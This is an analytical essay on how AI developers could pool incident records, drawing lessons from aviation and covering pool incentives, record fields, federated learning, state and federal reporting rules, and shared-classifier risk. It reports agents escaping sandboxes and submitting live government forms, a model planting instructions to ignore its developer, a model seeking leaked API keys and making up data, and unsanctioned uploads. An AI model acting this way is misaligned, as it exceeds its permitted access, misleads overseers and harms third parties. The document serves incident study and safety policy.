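Two airlines that fly the same type of aircraft can usually assume that a design fault in one fleet is present in the other. AI developers can rarely assume this, since even small language models with the same safety training differed in which jailbreaks worked on them. The closest equivalent to a shared aircraft type is a published model that several companies build on.

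Aircraft also change slowly. An airliner may fly for 25 years, so fixing a fault discovered in its fifth year can help for another twenty. Even so, in Haunschild and Sullivan's study, an airline's last three years of failures predicted its accident rate better than its whole history did. An AI company may replace its models several times in three years, after which a transcript of an attack on an old model may be useful only as a test. Descriptions of situations should stay useful longer, since cars will still encounter lanes closed with cones after today's driving software has been replaced.

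The causes of AI failures are also often less clear. Schulze, Barlow and Angus note in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments* that organisations have been shown to learn where failures are rare and have fairly clear causes, but whether they learn where failures are common and the causes ambiguous is less certain. AI looks more like a hospital than an airline in both respects. The largest US airlines had about one accident or incident in every 85,000 departures, while jailbreaks got past the small models in the earlier study more than a quarter of the time. Anthropic changed its explanation of its own models' break-ins within about six weeks.

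One advantage of frequent failures is that a developer can run a controlled trial, counting them with and without another company's data. An airline can't do this because it can't repeat a year as if it had never read its competitors' accident reports.

The lack of independent investigators is probably the most serious difference, because Dahlin and Baum's later railroad study and the worldwide airline study both gave much of the credit to outside bodies. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of both the airlines and the FAA, investigates US airline crashes and publishes its findings and recommendations. AI companies mostly investigate themselves, and outside evaluators such as METR see only what the company agrees to show them.

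Companies that choose which failures to share can also mislead each other without lying. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* explains how this happens when people study only the companies that survive. If a risky practice bankrupts half of the companies that adopt it and makes the other half rich, anyone who looks only at the survivors will think it works. AI developers that shared only the failures they believed they had fixed would similarly make their fixes look more effective than they are. For example, Waymo's June software update would have looked like a success until its cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn.

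### What AI developers have in common

Different models can still fail for the same reason if their developers share a supplier or a training method, or if the models are used in the same place. Three of the four companies whose models broke into real systems in 2026 had used the same supplier of test environments. Prompts from Anthropic's public datasets appear in four of the five safety datasets compared earlier, so an error in them could affect many models. Self-driving cars with different sensors drive on the same freeways and encounter the same traffic cones.

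The bank study partly supports this argument, because it found that failures in the same local market were more useful than distant ones. The two airline accidents are a closer parallel. One involved ice on a plane and the other missing engine covers, but both came from pressure to leave on time. Similarly, the OpenAI and Anthropic models reached the internet in different ways, but many were working on tasks they couldn't complete.

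This argument applies only to failures with a shared cause, and nobody has measured how common those are in AI. A developer could make a rough estimate by counting how many of its last 50 serious failures began with a supplier, dataset, base model, training method or road that another developer also uses. If the count is 30, aviation is a fairly good guide to what the developer might gain from other companies' reports. If it is three, the developer should expect to gain much less.

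## Setting up a shared pool that developers will contribute to

Two developers with many failures in common still can't learn from each other if both keep their records private, as most companies do. A shared pool has to give companies a reason to contribute, and it has to collect records that other developers can use.

### Why companies hold back

Software for sharing crash data already exists, but self-driving companies rarely share more than the law requires. Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed twelve employees of these companies who work with crash and near-crash data every day, and found two barriers to sharing more.

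A crash dataset reflects the models and infrastructure a company uses to make its cars safer, so a rival could gain valuable know-how from it. The data also takes a lot of effort to prepare, and sharing it is a political matter even within a company.

The other barrier is that the interviewees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, not a public good. Twelve interviewees are too few to show how common this view is, but it fits the way companies behave. If it is common, better sharing tools alone won't bring in enough contributions.

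A company can want a pool to exist and still prefer not to contribute. Suppose each of six companies can prepare one useful record for $10,000, and each record saves every other company $4,000. If all six contribute, each spends $10,000 and saves $20,000. But if one company withholds its record while the other five contribute, it still saves $20,000 and spends nothing.

A rule that only contributors may use the pool brings in records, but it also rewards companies for sending their most trivial ones, so someone has to check a sample for quality. Sandhaus and colleagues also suggest offsetting the cost of preparing the data and using universities as intermediaries.

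### Lawsuits, privacy, competition law and attack methods

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report may describe what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. These details help other developers, but they could help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much. One remedy is a safe harbour, which protects a company from some penalties if it reports early. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends trying this. A safe harbour keeps the details in the report but weakens the penalties.

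Removing the contributor's name does more damage to the record, because hiding the company usually means removing the name of the base model too, and a shared base model is one of the best signs that two systems share weaknesses. Removing both names may also give the company little protection, since other companies may be able to identify the base model from how it responds to jailbreaks.

US aviation law gives accident investigations partial protection. Courts can't admit the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident as evidence in a suit for damages, but the parties may use the facts its investigators gathered. A law on AI incidents could similarly protect a developer's analysis of the cause without protecting its logs.

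Privacy is a bigger problem for street recordings and real users' conversations than for red-team transcripts. Companies usually blur faces and delete names. But a blurred face no longer shows whether a pedestrian was looking at the car, and a request to harass someone may look harmless once the name is gone. Replacing each name with an invented one preserves more of the meaning.

Competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other about matters such as prices and release plans. The Frontier Model Forum therefore set up legal and technical safeguards before its members began sharing, and it lets recipients use the shared information only for safety and security. An engineer who learns from a shared record why a model fails can repair the fault, but may not be free to use that knowledge to make the model more capable.

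A record of a successful attack can also teach people to attack. The usual remedy is to share it only with a small group, often after the contributor has fixed its own system. This leaves out small developers, and everyone else stays exposed while the contributor works on its fix.

### What a record has to contain

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website. According to Hoefer, the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of the form but looked for the real one when the copy failed to load. The record below is entirely fictional and describes a similar failure at another company.

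| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System configuration | An agent with a web browser, built on a named public base model. Its instructions told it to stay on the practice site, but the network let it go anywhere. |
| Situation | The agent had to complete a practice visa form. The practice site was sometimes down, and the instructions didn't cover that case. |
| Sequence | The page failed three times. The agent searched the web for the form, opened the government's site and submitted the form there. |
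| Frequency | 60 live submissions in 240 runs where the page failed, and none in 5,000 runs where it loaded. |
| Evidence for the cause | Engineers reran the agent from the third page failure. It submitted a live form in 27 of 100 reruns, and in none of 100 when they restored the page at that point. |
| Confidence | High that the failed page triggers the behaviour. Low about why the agent considers the live site acceptable. |
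| Fix | The network now blocks every site except the practice one. The instructions now tell the agent to stop if the page fails. |
| Whether the fix worked | In 600 later runs where the page failed, no form reached the live site, but the agent tried to submit one in 138. |

The last row is probably the most valuable to another developer, who might otherwise copy only the new instruction and gain almost nothing. The agent tried to reach the live site in 25% of runs before the fix and 23% afterwards, so the instruction made little or no difference, and it was the network block that kept the agent off the site.

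The record keeps the evidence separate from the cause because a contributor can be wrong about the cause, as Anthropic was in July. Each record therefore needs a version number, and the pool should send corrections to everyone who downloaded an earlier version. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies submit premature, unreliable reports when deadlines assume they already know the root cause. A pool could ask for the configuration, situation and sequence within days and for the rest later.

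State laws require little more than the date and a brief summary, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, which is much less than the record above contains. They write that after OpenAI first disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, outsiders still wanted to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what prompts and incentives the models had, and whether anything similar had happened before. A record like the one above would cover the first two questions, and the pool should probably add a field for the third.

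A developer can complete such a record only if it kept the logs. GovAI wants the rules to specify which data developers must preserve. It also wants more reliable ways to tell which agent did what.

### Logs, scenarios, causes or model updates

Federated learning lets companies train a model together without exchanging any records. A coordinator sends every member the same model, such as a safeguard classifier. Each member trains it on its own private records and returns only the changes to the model's parameters. The coordinator averages the changes, usually giving more weight to members with more records:

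new model = old model + Σ (nₖ / N) × changeₖ

where nₖ is the number of records that company k has and N is the total. The coordinator then sends out the new model, and the members repeat the process.

Every member has to train the same architecture, which works for a separate classifier but doesn't let companies combine what their own, differently built models have learned. The averaging also favours large contributors. If one lab has 9,000 transcripts and another has 1,000, the first lab's changes make up 90% of the average, and the second lab gets a classifier that mostly fits the first lab's cases and rules. The second lab can then fine-tune the classifier on its own transcripts.

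The method also doesn't guarantee privacy, because someone who sees a company's changes can sometimes reconstruct parts of its records. Encryption can hide each company's changes and reveal only their sum, but then the coordinator can't tell whether a member has sent faulty or malicious ones. Adding a little random noise can hide one transcript among thousands, but hiding one company among six takes noise about as large as that company's entire contribution, which could obscure what the classifier learned.

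| What the contributor shares | What the recipient can do | What the contributor gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | Check the diagnosis, test a monitor, build tests, train a model | The most, including personal data and working methods |
| Scenarios | Search its own logs and build tests | The situations its system handles badly |
| Causes | Repair a shared supplier or procedure, or check its own design for the same weakness | An admission that may matter in court |
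| Model updates | Use a better shared classifier | Possibly traces of its records |

Of the four, only model updates give the recipient's engineers nothing to read, so the engineers can't use them to find a fault in their own system or to learn that a supplier left a connection open. I expect most pools would do best to share scenarios and causes by default, and to share raw logs only for a few serious failures, under stricter terms.

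### What other developers receive in December 2026

OpenAI's public disclosures probably give outside developers the most usable information. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) summarises six incidents that OpenAI described on September 16. In one, an unreleased model had written jailbreak-like instructions into summaries of its own context, including directions to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, a model searched GitHub for exposed API keys (credentials for software services) and then made up earnings data when it couldn't get the real figures. Models had also uploaded files to public hosting sites without asking.

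Another developer could search its own logs for each of these behaviours the same day, without knowing anything about how OpenAI trains its models.

OpenAI also set itself deadlines of six business days to publish incidents that are ready for disclosure and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially ones that involve other organisations, will take longer, so the most serious incidents may be the slowest to appear. The deadlines also don't speed up detection. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October.

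Voluntary disclosure also depends on the company. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind.

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement, which its members signed in March 2025, gives usable information to a much smaller group. So far the participants are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information in three categories:

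- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats, meaning who might try to steal or tamper with a model, and how
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons, hacking ability and autonomy

The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms, but its brief gives no figures or examples. The Forum hopes to admit other frontier developers. All four companies whose models broke into real systems in 2026 are members, although the disclosure that prompted Anthropic's search was public.

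State incident laws give other developers almost no information. California's law is in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect at the start of 2027. All three define a reportable "critical safety incident" the same way, according to Arnold and Llerena. Three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and it must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

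California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold, GovAI reports. Arnold and Llerena's analysis suggests why. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, which leaves only the fourth category. That category requires deception, and the models may have deceived OpenAI or may just have used every available means to finish the task. The deception must also occur outside a test designed to elicit it, a condition that was arguably met because OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking ability. The increased risk of catastrophe is the hardest condition to satisfy, since a break-in with limited damage is far less serious than mass casualties. In effect, a company doesn't have to report anything until it has settled questions that only an investigation could answer.

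Even for a reportable incident, the state would receive only a short notice. Some state laws also restrict what agencies may share about companies' internal use of their models.

OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident. But EU rules don't require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry, according to GovAI. Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act allows confidential information to be exchanged with other countries under a confidentiality agreement, so another government may learn a lesson that other developers don't.

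The US federal government is still developing its process for disclosing incidents. In October the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The practices also cover near misses.

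The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly meet this definition. Jailbreaks fall outside it because someone told the model to misbehave, and that excludes most red-team transcripts. The practices include telling affected parties, the government and the public. Nobody has settled what the agencies will pass on to other developers, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists incident information sharing as future work.

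On October 28, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot in which countries would agree on common incident categories and share information securely, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Wong also wants to learn from failures that businesses and governments notice when they use AI models. Those records could be especially valuable because the developer doesn't choose which ones to share. The pilot is still a proposal, so developers can't get data from it yet.

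The same is true of the industry's planned standards body. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the body with Anthropic and Google, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027 and have modelled it on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. It would set standards for reporting safety incidents, among other things, but its enforcement powers are undecided. Meta and many developers of open models will probably not be part of the first round of assessments, according to 李's Chinese news report *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. If the body required a common record with fields like those above, it could make every other arrangement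 more useful.

### Independent investigation or confidential sharing

GovAI argues that voluntary arrangements leave too much to companies' discretion. The public learned of the 2026 incidents from independent research and announcements by AI companies, victims and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of serious cases, followed by checks that developers have fixed the problem and shared the lessons.

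The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies stop sharing candidly if they fear that doing so will lead to penalties or lawsuits, or help their competitors. It wants formal reporting to be narrowly defined and near misses to be shared voluntarily, because a broad duty to report would bury the important reports. It also warns against rules that would require companies to report a finding to the government once they share it with other companies. The Forum's members are the companies that would be investigated, so its view deserves some discount, but its worry about candour is reasonable.

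The two proposals are compatible for most failures. Aviation, for example, has both confidential reports of small mistakes and independent investigations of crashes. The proposals differ mainly on whether near misses should fall under mandatory rules, and the answer depends partly on how many there are. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, writes that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar sandbox escapes may have happened over the summer. If investigating one took five people two months, investigating a thousand would take more than 800 person-years.

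Nobody could investigate every incident, but a company could file a short record of each. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest a light duty for a wide range of incidents and a heavier one for a few. They would also let companies combine and anonymise reports, which reduces the burden but removes details that another developer needs.

For serious incidents, the evidence favours GovAI. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only while gathering transcripts for METR, and railroads seem to have learned from each other's accidents mainly through outside agencies. It is less clear who should investigate. Johnson reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established security firms. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that California's latest proposals include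 independent monitors for AI labs.

An investigator with legal powers could also require other developers to act on its findings. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of an incident. It defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the developer's pre-release safety argument, even if nobody is hurt. Apollo Research suggests that after a case involving a biological weapon, the agency might require AI developers to change their jailbreak classifiers. But if every developer made the same change, any mistake in it would affect all of them.

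### Could a pool make every system fail alike?

Suppose five developers each have their own classifier. Each classifier misses 10% of attacks, and the misses are independent. The developers then pool their transcripts and adopt one shared classifier that misses 4%.

| For a given attack | Five separate classifiers | One shared classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of systems it gets past | 0.5 | 0.2 |
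| Chance that it gets past at least one | 41% | 4% |
| Chance that it gets past all five | 0.001% | 4% |

The shared classifier is better on the first two rows and much worse on the third. Someone who wants instructions for a poison needs only one model to provide them, so in that case the second row matters most and the pool is a clear improvement. The third row matters more when systems back each other up. If every driverless taxi in a city misreads the same temporary sign, the taxis may block the streets in a way that one fleet's error could not.

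Developers already share datasets and suppliers, so real systems are not independent. The separate classifiers would therefore fail together more often than the table suggests, and a pool would add less new risk.

A pool can measure whether its members' weaknesses are becoming more alike by having each member test its system on the same new attacks, none of which came from the pool. Suppose one system misses 5% of 10,000 attacks and another misses 4%. If their failures were independent, about 20 attacks would get past both. If 60 get past both before the two companies join and 150 do a year later, while their separate miss rates stay the same, their weaknesses have become more alike.

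Sharing tests carries less of this risk than sharing a classifier or training data, because each developer can fix the fault in its own way. If members train on pooled records, the pool should keep a list of which members used each record. Those members can then remove a record and retrain if they learn that it was mislabeled or planted by an attacker.

A pool can also narrow what people look for. If every red team works through the same list of known attacks, they may all overlook the same unknown ones, and contributors may not report a failure that fits none of the pool's categories. Members should keep part of their red-teaming separate from the pool, and the record form should have a category for failures that nobody has named yet.
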